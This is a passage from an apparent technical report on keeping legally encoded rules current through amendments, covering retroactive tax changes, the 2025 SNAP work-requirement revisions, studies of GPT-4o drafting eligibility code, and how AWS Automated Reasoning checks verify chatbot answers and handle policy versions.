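Take the imaginary flat tax again, at 25% for 2016. On 10 April an official charges €500 on a March salary of €2,000. On 15 June parliament cuts the rate to 22%, backdated to 1 January. An engineer updates the program on 1 July. Anyone who asks for the tax on the March salary gets these answers:

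| Date of the calculation | Program's answer | Correct under the law at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April | €500 | €500 |
| 20 June | €500 | €440 |
| 10 July | €440 | €440 |

The employee is owed €60, but the official made no mistake in April. The calculation of 20 June was already wrong when someone made it, because the engineer had not yet updated the file. If the engineer replaced 0.25 with 0.22 and kept no copy of the old file, a reviewer could neither reproduce the April bill nor tell these two cases apart.

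The program therefore needs two timelines. The first records the dates to which rules apply, here 1 January. The second records successive versions of the rules, and an organisation can keep it by saving every release of its encoding with a date, as Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks do with immutable policy versions. The printed housing benefit program, *Implémentation de texte législatif* (2022), lists the date and time of the last change to each source file. Those dates belong to the second timeline because they record changes to the code, not the periods the rules cover. An auditor who wants to measure the delay between 15 June and 1 July also needs the date of enactment.

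Retroactive amendments also reduce the benefit of dated tests. A test that expects €500 for March 2016 is correct until 15 June and wrong afterwards. An engineer who assumes that old tests never need editing could mistake the test's failure for a bug in the new version.

### Abrogation and annulment

*Changing Legal Systems*, a two-part 2008 paper by Governatori and Rotolo, distinguishes two ways of removing a legal rule. Annulment removes the rule and all its effects, including past ones. Abrogation usually removes the rule only for the future, so its past effects can survive, though some abrogations cancel some of those too. The terms vary between countries.

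In their example, a 2006 rule classifies anyone with an income below €5,000 as needy, and another entitles needy people to a free council house. A woman with an income of €4,000 therefore qualifies for a house. In 2007 the legislature removes the first rule retroactively. It lowers the income limit to €3,000 and makes needy people eligible for medical aid.

| | Old rule annulled | Old rule abrogated |
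|---|---|---|
| Her right to a house from 2006 | Lost | Can continue |
| Her status as needy in 2007 | No | No |
| Medical aid in 2007 | No | No |

With abrogation, a program has to preserve her right to the house but not the classification that gave her that right. If it also kept the classification, she would receive medical aid even though her income is above the new limit.

Deleting the old rule from the knowledge base doesn't achieve this, because the program could then no longer derive her right to the house. Deleting the conclusion "has a right to a house" would be wrong if she also qualifies under a separate rule for disabled people, because annulling the income rule should not affect that entitlement.

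The second part of the paper, by Governatori and Rotolo, gives every rule two time labels, one for when it is in force and one for the version of the legal system that contains it. To answer a question, the program selects a version of the legal system, then the rules within it that are in force on the relevant date. A retroactive amendment creates a new version with a different past and leaves the old version intact. An abrogated rule stays in the new version but has no further effect. For an annulled rule, the program also cancels every conclusion that depended on it, unless another rule independently supports that conclusion.

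The paper works through small examples and does not test the method on a statute. *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory in Defeasible Logic* (Rotolo, 2010) later softened the earlier claim that simpler methods could not cope, showing that they could capture significant aspects of annulment and abrogation under some restrictions. Many organisations could probably just save old versions of their rules and ask a lawyer which past decisions to reopen. But an engineer can't tell from the word "repealed" which kind of removal the legislature intended.

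A retroactive change has a more limited effect on a guardrail. If the shop lowers its refund threshold in June and backdates the change to March, the guardrail cannot block refunds it has already allowed. Running the new version over the log would at least identify the refunds it would have blocked, so staff could decide whether to act.

### When the structure changes

In OpenFisca, a parametric reform changes a number and a structural reform changes a formula. Suppose parliament replaces the flat tax with a charge of 10% on the first €1,000 of salary and 40% on the rest. Adding a dated number to the file cannot express this reform, because there is no longer a single rate.

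OpenFisca handles simple cases by dating the formulas too. According to a changelog reproduced by Safety CLI, a software security company, since version 14 an engineer can put a start date in a formula's name, and each formula ends when the next begins. The old flat tax stays available for old salaries. Dating the formulas is enough when the new formula uses the same facts as the old one. If the new tax depends on the number of children in the household, somebody has to add a question to the form, and records from before the reform may not contain the answer.

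A structural amendment can also affect rules that it doesn't mention. In 2007 Congress added a paragraph to section 121 that lets an unmarried widow or widower who sells within two years of the spouse's death use the $500,000 limit, if the couple met the conditions for joint returns immediately before the death. In Catala, the new exception goes directly under the new paragraph. But the existing code for `paragraph_A_applies` tests the conditions on the date of the sale, and the exception requires testing them immediately before the death. The engineer has to rewrite that rule to accept any date and check everything that uses it. The nationality program needed the same change when "parent" became "parent on a date".

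The DGFiP's 35,000 lines of C came from a more serious version of this problem. The authority needed to run the rules several times for one household, with different inputs, and compare the results. Dating the rules would not have helped, because a date lookup selects one version and applies it once, and M had no way to express a repeated calculation.

### The cost in expert time

The housing benefit project is the best guide to how much work encoding takes. Its 50 hours of paired work amount to 100 person-hours, so with the other 120 hours the total is about 220, or roughly two hours per page of law. At that rate, one person would need more than four years to encode the whole French tax code, which is about 3,500 pages long. This is a crude extrapolation, since much of the tax code has nothing to do with calculating income tax, but it suggests that a first encoding is feasible for a government.

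No comparable figure exists for keeping the housing benefit program up to date. A parametric change might take a few minutes plus a test. A structural change needs a lawyer and a Catala programmer to work together again, possibly at short notice, when the law changes. The Latent Damage System required the same scarce combination of legal and programming skills, though a language model might now draft the code.

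Every year, the DGFiP pays staff to edit the rules and lawyers to write new tests. It can justify the expense because the state needs the income tax. A shop with a two-page refund policy could not keep a lawyer and a programmer on hand for it, but it also has far fewer rules to maintain.

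## US food assistance rules and encoding by language models

Lawyers and programmers spent about 220 hours encoding the French housing benefit rules, not counting later amendments. If language models could do most of that work, it could be practical for an agency to encode its rules again whenever they changed. Researchers at Georgetown University have tried using language models to encode the rules of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, which helps low-income households in the United States buy food.

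SNAP's rules are hard to keep current because so many bodies write them. Congress sets the main conditions, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) adds regulations and adjusts benefit amounts for price changes every October. States choose among options that federal law leaves open and publish the resulting rules in their own manuals. Kennan, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, collected manuals from six states, which ran from 350 pages in Alaska to 1,395 in California. The Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) and Related Nutrition Programs in P.L. 119-21* (2025) counts 53 agencies that run the program. Each must code every change into the system that decides its cases, work that one state practitioner described to the Georgetown team as "a scramble".

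### The work requirement before and after July 2025

Some adults can receive SNAP for only three months in any three years unless they work, or take part in a work program, for at least 20 hours a week. Section 6(o)(3) of the Food and Nutrition Act lists the people exempt from this limit. USDA (2024) published a final rule on the time limit on 17 December 2024, and Congress rewrote the list less than seven months later.

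The old conditions below come from the U.S. Code's *Title 7—Agriculture*, and the new ones come from the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 119–21* (2025). The rules are slightly simplified, and the ages follow USDA's interpretation.

```
Before 4 July 2025
x is outside the time limit if
    x is under 18, or 55 or older
    or x is medically unfit for work
    or x is responsible for a child under 18 in the household
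    or x is pregnant
    or x has an exemption under section 6(d)(2)
    or x is homeless
    or x is a veteran
    or x is 24 or younger and was in foster care at 18

From 4 July 2025
x is outside the time limit if
    x is under 18, or 65 or older
    or x is medically unfit for work
    or x is responsible for a child under 14 in the household
    or x is pregnant
    or x has an exemption under section 6(d)(2)
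    or x is an Indian, Urban Indian or California Indian
```

Section 6(d)(2) covers people such as half-time students and those who care for an incapacitated person. Congress did not touch it.

Replacing the first block with the second would be only part of the job. An engineer would have to make at least these changes:

| Part of the encoding | Change |
|---|---|
| Upper age | Add a new value from 4 July 2025, and delete the stored return to the old limit of 49 on 1 October 2030 |
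| Children | Use 14 in this rule only |
| Homeless people, veterans, former foster children | End all three exceptions in 2025 instead of 2030 |
| Native Americans | Add three exceptions, their definitions from a health care statute, and new questions on the form |
| Waivers for areas with few jobs | Require unemployment above 10%, or 1.5 times the national rate in Alaska and Hawaii |
| Alaska and Hawaii | Add a temporary exemption that ends by 31 December 2028 |
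| General work requirements | Stop assuming that everyone under the time limit is also under these |
| Letters to recipients | Tell people aged 55 to 64 about the limit, and correct the list of exceptions |

The 2030 date is easy to miss. A 2023 law raised the age limit only temporarily, so a careful engineer would have stored its expiry date in advance. If that entry were left in place, the program would work correctly for five years and then start wrongly exempting people in their fifties.

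Some similar ages must stay as they are. SNAP still defines "elderly" as 60 or older, which affects deductions for medical and housing costs, and the new age of 14 doesn't apply to the deduction for dependent care. The nationality program's shared definition of "parent" saved work when the law changed, but if several SNAP rules share one definition of "dependent child", changing 18 to 14 in that definition would make the other rules wrong.

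### People aged 60 to 64

SNAP also has general work requirements, such as registering for work, for people aged 16 to 59. Until 2025, everyone subject to the time limit fell within that age range, so a computer program could check the general requirements first and skip the time limit for anyone they didn't cover. Under the new law, that shortcut wrongly exempts everyone aged 60 to 64 from the time limit.

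The reason is that an exemption from the general requirements carries over to the time limit only if section 6(d)(2) lists it, and the age range is in section 6(d)(1). USDA explained this eleven months after the law took effect, in *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill* (2026). An earlier memo, the Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025* (2025), had placed the age limit in section 6(d)(3), which covers strikers. Georgia DHS's *3355 Able-Bodied Adults Without Dependents (ABAWD)*, a chapter of the state's manual, dates its new age range to July 2025 but still makes being "a work registrant" a condition of the time limit. An engineer who encoded that condition and ended registration at 60 would reproduce the error.

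The regression tests have to change too. In these examples nobody is working, and no exception applies apart from any shown:

| Test case | Old law | New law |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 57 | No limit | Limit applies |
| Aged 62 | No limit | Limit applies, but the state can't require job training |
| Aged 62, cares for an incapacitated person | No limit | No limit |
| Aged 40, only child is 15 | No limit | Limit applies |
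| Aged 40, homeless veteran | No limit | Limit applies |
| Aged 40, member of a federally recognised tribe | Limit applies | No limit |
| Aged 52, in November 2030 | No limit | Limit applies |

Each test also needs a date. The law took effect the day the president signed it, but the Food and Nutrition Service issued its memo on the exceptions three months later. The agency told states to apply the new conditions to new applications and to recertifications, the periodic reviews of existing cases. For a current recipient, the program therefore needs the dates of both the law and the last review.

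States were even slower to update their manuals. North Carolina's health department revised its manual effective 1 December, a month after the federal grace period for errors had ended (NCDHHS, 2025). According to the State of Oklahoma's undated notice *Changes to SNAP policies regarding able-bodied adults without dependents (ABAWD)*, the previous round of changes, from 2023, had not yet reached the state's written policy because of the rulemaking process. In these states, encoding the manual, as Bench-Capon and Coenen advised for British benefits offices, would have meant encoding repealed law.

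USDA ended some of the old waivers early, then reversed that decision because of litigation (Ballotpedia, 2026). An engineer who had deleted those waivers from the encoded rules would have had to restore them, even though Congress had repealed the provision that authorized them.

From fiscal year 2028, a state whose errors amount to 6% or more of the value of its food assistance payments will generally have to cover 5% to 15% of its benefit costs, which the federal government now pays in full.

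### Two readings of "over 65"

Congress exempted people "under 18, or over 65" from the three-month time limit on food assistance. USDA and the State of Connecticut read this as exempting anyone who has turned 65, so the limit applies from 18 to 64. Georgia DHS gives the range as 18 through 65, until the month of the 66th birthday. Under the rules as written, an unemployed 65-year-old could lose benefits after three months in Georgia but not in Connecticut.

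Georgia's version is arguably closer to ordinary English, and the disagreement is old. The Foundation for Government Accountability's *Closing the Food Stamp Loophole That Allows 50-Year-Olds to Avoid Work* (2019) criticized regulations from the last days of the Clinton administration for interpreting "over 50" as 50 or older. The foundation campaigns for stricter work rules, but it was right that the regulations didn't match the statute.

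In code, the two readings are `age >= 65` and `age > 65`, and a language model could produce either. A reviewer who compared `age > 65` with the statute might well approve it.

### The Georgetown experiments

Kennan and colleagues, from Georgetown's Beeck Center and Massive Data Institute, ran four experiments between June 2024 and February 2025. They used GPT-4o, along with the web versions of ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and Gemini (1.5 Flash). The experiments covered both SNAP and Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes.

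The researchers first asked all three systems questions about eligibility. The answers averaged just over 4 out of 5 for being current and specific to the state, but about 3 for completeness. The researchers then gave GPT-4o the official manuals. Its SNAP answers scored between 4.2 and 4.8 for accuracy, depending on the state, and between 1.7 and 3.2 for completeness. When asked for Georgia's eligibility criteria, GPT-4o began with an age range of 53 to 59 that applied for a single year, and it never mentioned income. The researchers also saw it overemphasise recent policies and overlook older ones that still applied, which is a problem in a tool for handling amendments.

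The third experiment came closer to encoding the rules. When the researchers asked for the rules directly, the results varied with the wording, so they wrote a template by hand, with blanks for items such as income limits and citizenship requirements. GPT-4o filled in the blanks for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas, first from memory and then with passages retrieved from official policy documents.

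Without the source text, GPT-4o got every income and asset limit wrong and every work requirement right. With it, GPT-4o got everything right except a few items, such as Pennsylvania's deductions and how long Georgia approves a household for. The Georgia passage was missing from the researchers' database, and GPT-4o gave a wrong answer instead of leaving the field blank.

The source text would matter even more now because GPT-4o's training ended before July 2025, so even a correct account of the work requirements from its training data would include conditions that Congress has since repealed. A template with a blank for the upper age limit is easy to update when that limit changes, but a template written in 2024 would have no blank for tribal membership, and someone has to notice that the new law needs one.

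In the last experiment, GPT-4o wrote Python code to decide whether a Georgia applicant had to register for work. The researchers supplied a passage from the manual and had checked that it contained all the necessary rules. They tried three methods:

- A short prompt produced a program that could crash, because it tested a variable called `school_status` without ever asking for its value.
- A detailed prompt with eight steps produced the best program, though it was only partly correct.
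- A three-stage method, in which GPT-4o wrote a summary, then an outline of the program, then the code, produced a program that didn't run. The outline exempted every carer, while the manual exempts only those who care for an incapacitated person or a child under six.

The detailed prompt included an instruction to store the rules in a format that is easy to update, but GPT-4o wrote the thresholds into the program's logic. An engineer would have to search the code for them after an amendment.

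The team had no test cases written by policy experts and judged the programs by reading them. It also tested only initial encodings of the rules, so the experiments don't measure how much work an amendment would require.

### Results from other models

GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so these results probably don't show what current models can do. An agent that runs its own code would find the missing `school_status` and fix it within seconds. The mistake about carers is more worrying because a program containing it can run without errors.

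*Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) got better results from GPT-4o on an easier task, recording what legal provisions contain rather than deciding cases with them. The model turned 13 state data breach laws into Python classes, which are structured records of each provision's contents and cross-references. Nearly all the output compiled, and performance dropped only slightly on statutes that were new to the method.

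*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) tested decisions in tax cases. Models translated tax rules and the facts of a case into a logic program, which then computed the answer. When they had to translate the statutes themselves, without an expert's version, performance rose sharply with model size. All the larger models solved at least 10% of the cases, which is a low bar. For OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, this method was the most successful of those tested. The researchers suggested that with further progress "entire legal systems could be distilled into programmatic logic".

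People may miss errors when they check rules written by a language model. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a very small trial in which the January 2024 version of ChatGPT-4 translated four legal statements into formal rules. Its mistakes included relying on a software interface that didn't exist. The author, who had designed the framework and was judging the output, didn't notice three of the failures until he was preparing the paper. That model is long out of date, and better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining errors may still be hard to spot in plausible rules, perhaps harder than before.

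### Tests that span an amendment

The best evidence on changing law comes from South Korea. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, encoded the test for whether a company counts as a small or medium enterprise, a status that brings tax and procurement benefits. In 2015 the government replaced the test's limits on employees and capital with limits on revenue. A transitional provision let companies that already had the status keep it until 31 March 2018. This provision appears at the end of the amending decree, so an engineer who encodes only the main text will miss it.

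Most studies check an encoding against answers from someone who has read the same law. Bae instead checked his against 10,901 annual records in which listed companies stated their own status. His rules agreed with 83–86% of the records when they omitted the transitional provision and with 89–90% when they included it.

The records also provide a test of Bae's interpretation. Lawyers can read the provision to mean either that a company above the new limits loses its status in April 2018, once the protection ends, or that it keeps it for three more years. The readings gave different results for 189 of the records, and 130 of those supported Bae's view that the status ended. This is decent evidence because companies had a reason to claim the status, but they can also misread the law, and Bae does not regard the question as settled.

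Four language models then wrote rules from different selections of the legal text. No way of selecting the text gave better results for all four. Supplying the right provisions seemed to help more when Bae graded the results against his own reading than when he graded them against the companies' records, though he attributes part of this difference to how he set up the comparison.

The same thing could happen with SNAP. Suppose an analyst in Georgia approves `age > 65` and also writes the test for a 65-year-old. The test passes because the rule and the test reflect the same person's reading. Federal quality control reviews a sample of each state's cases and is more independent, but it finds the error only after the state has refused people benefits.

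Before encoding starts, someone has to work out the amended text. Congress often amends by instruction, for example by "striking clause (ii) and inserting the following". Bae cites a 2025 study by Prior and colleagues in which language models carried out such steps on German statutes exactly right only half the time. He also cites a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues in which nine models, tested on Chinese court judgments from around the time of a major reform, were strongly biased towards the newer law. A model with that bias might apply the 2025 exceptions to an appeal about benefits from 2024.

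### Does the expert work shrink or move?

On the optimistic view, encoding rules with language models takes so little work that keeping up with changes is no longer a serious problem. A state could ask for a new draft the day after Congress votes, run the old and new encodings on last month's cases, and have staff review only the cases whose results differ. That comparison would quickly reveal a mistake that affected everyone aged 60 to 64. Legislators could also test an amendment before passing it. Kennan and colleagues hoped that people could review logic and code instead of writing it.

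But reviewing also takes expertise. The reviewer must know that "dependent child" keeps its old meaning elsewhere in SNAP, and that an exemption under one paragraph carries over but one under another doesn't. The French lawyer and programmer also settled unclear points of law together as they wrote, whereas a model settles them and may not disclose it. A model could list its assumptions if asked, and current models may do this well, but the list helps only if it includes the one that turns out to be wrong.

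If an agency has the model generate the entire encoding again after each amendment, rules unrelated to the amendment may change, and someone has to check them all. If the agency asks for the smallest possible edit to the existing rules, the reviewer has far less to read. Structural correspondence helps here for the same reason it helped human engineers. In both the Georgetown and Korean experiments, models wrote rules from the legal text, so neither experiment shows how well a model edits a working encoding.

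Kennan and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had measured how much effort the models save, and thought the work might shift from programmers to policy analysts, which seems the most likely outcome. For the income limits that change every October, a template and the source text may already reduce the job to a few minutes of checking. Encoding the July 2025 amendment would still take someone who knows SNAP well, but probably much less of a programmer's time. Experts can't settle the meaning of "over 65", because informed people disagree about it, so a state needs a ruling from USDA or a court.

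State agencies at least employ people who know the program. In a small business, the person who wrote the refund policy can explain it but may be unable to read the code a model produces from it.

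## Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) announced the general release of Automated Reasoning checks, which lets businesses buy rule translation, checking and record-keeping as one service. The customer uploads a policy document, such as a staff handbook, and language models translate it into formal rules. When a chatbot answers a question about the policy, the service checks the answer against those rules. A separate AWS product, based on Cedar, checks the tools an agent tries to use.

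An, Bayless and colleagues give the fullest description of the checks in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Almost all of these researchers work for AWS, so their test results are the vendor's own.

### From handbook to rules

The service first splits the document into passages. A language model goes through each passage, picks out the statements it can express formally, and writes them in SMT-LIB, a standard notation for SMT solvers that puts each operator before the things it applies to. The parental leave rule in AWS's documentation reads:

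```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12))
    eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

The arrow means "if ... then", so a full-time employee with more than 12 months of service is eligible. If a rule has faulty syntax, the service sends it back to the model for repair. It then merges the results, combining variables that mean nearly the same thing and renaming those that have the same name but different meanings. In one trial, a 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

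Every variable also has an English description, which guides the models that later translate the chatbot's answers. The description of `tenureMonths` explains that the variable counts complete months of continuous employment and that two years means 24. Without this description, a model might record two years as 2. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls these descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy.

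Customers can then vet the rules, though the service doesn't require it. Automatic checks look for unused variables and contradictions. Reviewers who don't read SMT-LIB can see each rule as an English sentence. Fixed templates produce these sentences, so no language model can introduce a mistake at that stage.

Reviewers can also trace the rules back to the source document. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) describes links from the rules and variables to the original text. The links appear in a fidelity report, which breaks the document into numbered statements and lists the ones that support each rule. The report also gives two scores between 0 and 1. The coverage score estimates how much of the document the rules represent, and the accuracy score estimates how faithfully they represent it.

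British Coal's jeopardy tool relied on similar links, but engineers had to make them by hand. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* suggests sharing the report with the people who wrote the document, who can then check the rules without reading any logic. The scores are estimates, and a high score doesn't prove that a rule is right.

### How the solver judges an answer

Suppose an employee tells their company's chatbot that they are full-time and have worked there for 18 months, and asks whether they can take parental leave. The chatbot says yes. Three language models separately translate this exchange into premises (`isFullTime` is true, `tenureMonths` is 18) and a claim (`eligibleForParentalLeave` is true). An SMT solver then checks the premises and claim against the rules.

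In the table, M stands for all the rules together, P for the premises and C for the claim. The symbol ⊨ ("entails") means that whenever everything on its left is true, everything on its right is also true.

| Finding | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | The rules don't allow these facts to occur together |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | Given the rules and facts, the claim must be false |
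| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | Given the rules and facts, the claim must be true |
| Satisfiable | Neither C nor ¬C follows | The claim could be true or false |

The solver tests whether the claim is valid by searching for a situation in which the rules and premises hold but the claim is false. No such situation exists here, so the result is "valid". The service has to rule out "impossible" first, because contradictory premises entail every claim, including both "eligible" and "not eligible".

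An and colleagues illustrate "satisfiable" with an invented park. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot says that she can't afford it. With $37.50 admission, a 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax, she would pay $35.75, which is more than she has. But the park also sells credits at 60 cents per dollar of admission. Using them reduces her discount to 25%, which raises the pre-tax total to $38.125, but she can cover $15 of that with credits that cost her $9. After tax she pays about $35.34. Whether she can afford the visit therefore depends on whether she uses credits, and the service returns one scenario with them and one without. Two Claude models from 2025 accepted the chatbot's answer as correct.

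The "satisfiable" result also avoids the main danger of Prolog's negation as failure, which turns a missing rule into a "no". Under AWS's definitions, a missing rule leaves the answer undetermined, unless another rule in the policy denies everyone else.

Some answers get no verdict from the solver. By default, all three models must produce translations with the same logical meaning; otherwise, the service reports the translation as ambiguous. It also reports text that it can't translate. A "valid" finding covers only the translated part. In AWS's example, a student claims to be allowed to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may find the claim valid, probably with "fake" listed among the untranslated parts.

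The three-way comparison can catch errors in translating answers, but not in translating the handbook. If the model that wrote the rules misread a sentence, every later check repeats the mistake. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose a check that would suit this earlier step in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. A model encodes a statement, translates the encoding back into English, and encodes that English again. A formal tool then tests whether the two encodings are equivalent. They tried it on two Texas statutes. Agreement is evidence that the encoding is faithful, though a model could make the same mistake twice.

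### 99.4% soundness and 14.9% recall

An and colleagues tested the service on questions about 59 documents, using rules that no human had vetted. They took 377 correct answers from an existing dataset and added 186 that the service should not approve. They made most of these by altering correct answers, for instance by deleting a necessary condition or reversing the conclusion. Translations vary from run to run, so they ran every case three times. With all three models required to agree, the 1,689 decisions came out like this:

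| | Approved as valid | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| Other answers | 10 | 548 |

The paper defines soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. The service made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, so its soundness is 99.4%. The 962 correct answers that it failed to approve don't lower this figure. A guardrail that approved nothing would score 100%, and one that approved everything would still score 67%, because two thirds of the answers were correct.

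The service approved 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, a recall of 14.9%. It wrongly approved 10 of the 558 other answers, a false positive rate of 1.8%. Someone reading an approved answer might care more that 10 of the 179 approvals, or about one in 18, were wrong.

An and colleagues prefer soundness because a company running a chatbot wants to know how likely a request is to end in a wrong approval. But that likelihood also depends on how often the chatbot makes mistakes. At the same false positive rate, soundness would be 99.8% for a chatbot that got one answer in ten wrong and 98.2% for one that got every answer wrong.

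The paper also reports what happens with less agreement, and how a language model judge does when it reads the document directly:

| Method | Wrong approvals (of 558) | Correct approvals (of 1,131) | Soundness | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three of three agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% | 14.9% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, two of three agree | 14 | 191 | 99.2% | 16.9% |
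| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% | 28.0% |
| Model judge, three of three agree | 30 | 366 | 98.2% | 32.4% |
| Model judge, one call | 35 | 400 | 97.9% | 35.4% |

Requiring all translations to agree prevented 17 wrong approvals compared with using a single translation, but it also lost 148 correct ones. With one translation, the service did about as well as the three judges, so the solver alone made little difference on this test. The gain came from comparing translations. Requiring the three judges to agree removed only five wrong approvals, probably because judges can reach the same verdict for different reasons, while translations have to match in their logic.

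These results are somewhat old. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) posted the first version of the paper in November 2025, and the models it names all date from that year. Newer models would probably agree on the correct translation more often, which would raise recall. An and colleagues also acknowledge that the altered answers may differ from the mistakes chatbots really make.

AWS's advertising is harder to defend. In its February 2026 announcement, AWS claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", but on this benchmark the service detected 15% of them. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* explains in a closing note that the 99% refers to findings for which the translation was unambiguous, so it leaves out the ambiguous cases, in which a customer gets no verdict.

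When a correct answer fails the check, the chatbot can revise it using the service's feedback or pass the question to a person. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that the service approved from 9% to 46%. This measure relies on the service's own checks, so a more reassuring result comes from the benchmark's 14 questions that the documents couldn't answer. After up to ten rounds of revision, the service had approved an answer to one of them, while the other methods had approved answers to between 9 and 14. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, which might annoy a customer waiting in a chat window.

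### Vetting an airline's refund policy

An and colleagues also compared two encodings of Ryanair's refund policy, one as the models generated it and one that people had corrected. The correction took several person-hours. On 62 test cases, it raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44, and cut the number of wrong answers approved from two to none out of 18. The resulting "100% soundness" doesn't establish much, because it rests on only 18 wrong answers and the reviewers had used some of the test cases while correcting the rules. The improvement in recall, the share of correct answers approved, is more convincing.

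Part of the work was deciding what the policy meant. A language model can pick an interpretation, but only the airline can decide which one it will honour. For example, the policy says passengers may be entitled to a refund if their departure is delayed by at least five hours, but it doesn't say whether this includes people who waited and then took the flight. Some other refunds explicitly require that the passenger did not travel. The policy was also unclear about a death on the day of travel rather than before it.

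The models also mishandled exceptions. Near the beginning, the policy prohibits refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but a later section allows them for passengers who were denied boarding. The models encoded both statements as unconditional rules. For someone denied boarding, one rule requires a refund and the other prohibits it, so the service classified the passenger's situation as impossible.

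Catala would let an engineer mark the second rule as an exception to the first. But according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices*, rules in Automated Reasoning checks have no order of priority and all apply at once. The engineer therefore has to add "and the passenger was not denied boarding" to the general rule, which then depends on two sections of the policy. If the airline later adds an exception for passengers who miss a connection, the engineer has to write a new rule and edit the general one. If the engineer forgets the edit, a question from such a passenger produces an "impossible" finding, so the mistake is fairly easy to discover.

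### Parental leave after 6 months instead of 12

The AWS documentation gives the example of a company that revises its handbook to reduce the service required for parental leave from 12 months to 6. Someone at the company uploads the new handbook, describes the change in a sentence, and starts a workflow that proposes edits to the encoded rules.

The edits go into a working draft. AWS's *Deploy your Automated Reasoning policy in your application* describes how the customer saves the draft as a numbered version that nobody can modify. The company's guardrail will keep using version 1 whatever happens to the draft. This prevents a half-finished edit from reaching employees, but it also keeps the old rule in force until somebody completes every remaining step.

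The sample policy on the same page has two rules about parental leave. The first grants it to full-time employees with more than 12 months of service. The second denies it to anyone who is part-time or has 12 months or less. Both contain the number 12, so both need editing. For a full-time employee with 9 months of service, the findings would be:

| Rules changed to 6 months | Chatbot answers "eligible" | Chatbot answers "not eligible" |
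|---|---|---|
| Neither | Invalid | Valid |
| Only the rule that grants leave | Impossible | Impossible |
| Only the rule that denies leave | Satisfiable | Satisfiable |
| Both | Valid | Invalid |

Changing only one of the two rules leaves the service unable to approve either answer, so someone should notice the problem. Changing neither is worse, because the service then marks the wrong answer as valid, even though the solver reasons correctly from the rules it has.

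The engineer also has to decide what happens at exactly 6 months. AWS's best practices page describes its sample rule as covering employees with "12+ months", but the code underneath requires more than 12. Changing 12 to 6 while keeping the `>` sign would carry this error into the new version. The tutorial for Cedar had the same kind of error.

Next, the reviewer regenerates the fidelity report. A rule that still contained 12 should get a low accuracy score against the new handbook, and the link to its source would take the reviewer to a sentence that mentions 6. But if the reviewer supplies the previous handbook, an outdated rule will score well.

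Once the tests pass, the customer saves version 2. The request must include a hash, a short code computed from the rules, to ensure that the new version matches the draft the customer tested. Somebody then has to switch the guardrail from version 1 to version 2. Companies that deploy software automatically can export the rules to a file, keep it with their other code, and trigger the deployment by updating it. A "valid" finding lists the rules that support it and their policy version, so a company that logs its findings can later tell which version was used to approve an answer.

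Version numbers don't handle effective dates, however. Suppose the 6-month rule covers only requests made on or after 1 September. On 3 September, an employee with 9 months of service asks about a request she made in August. Version 2 would wrongly approve "eligible", but version 1 would give the wrong result for full-time colleagues with 9 months of service who applied in September. Like the shop's refund rule, the encoding needs the date of the request. AWS's variables can hold numbers, true-or-false values or items from a fixed list, but not dates, so the engineer would have to store the date as a number such as 20260901, or add a yes-or-no variable for requests made before the change.

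### Tests that still expect 12 months

AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* describes two kinds of stored test. In one, the service generates a situation from the rules, such as a full-time employee with 3 months of service who is eligible for leave, and a person marks whether it is possible. In the other, a person writes a question and an answer and records the finding they expect.

Many of these tests are still correct after the amendment, because an employee with two years of service is still eligible and one with 3 months is still ineligible. But a careful tester would also have written a case between the two thresholds. In such a test, a full-time employee with 9 months of service might ask about parental leave, and the chatbot answers that she is not eligible. The expected finding is "valid", which was right under the old handbook. Under the new one it should be "invalid", so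 the test fails as soon as somebody encodes the amendment properly.

Since June 2026, customers have been able to submit failing tests to the service. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes a workflow that finds the changes a policy needs to pass its tests. The workflow takes the current rules, at least one source document and, optionally, written instructions. It proposes an edit, simulates the effect on the stored tests, and tries again if they still fail. The customer then sees the proposed changes next to the old and new results of every test, and accepts or discards the whole proposal.

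This works well when the tests are right. If the 9-month test is out of date, the simplest way to make it pass is to change 6 back to 12. The workflow won't necessarily restore the repealed rule, because the new handbook supports 6 months and written instructions can help. But an ordinary mistake would make it likely. An HR officer might correct the rules by hand, see a test fail, start the workflow, and then pick the old edition of the handbook from the console's list of recently used documents. The document and the test would then both support 12 months, and the fidelity report would look good too if the officer ran it against the same edition.

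AWS's advice for the review screen would not help this officer. Its refinement post recommends trusting the test results over the list of changes, and warns that an edit which "regresses a previously passing test is not a fix". This is usually sensible, because few HR officers can predict the effect of a formal rule by reading it. But after an amendment, a correct edit should make some old tests fail, so the advice can be wrong.

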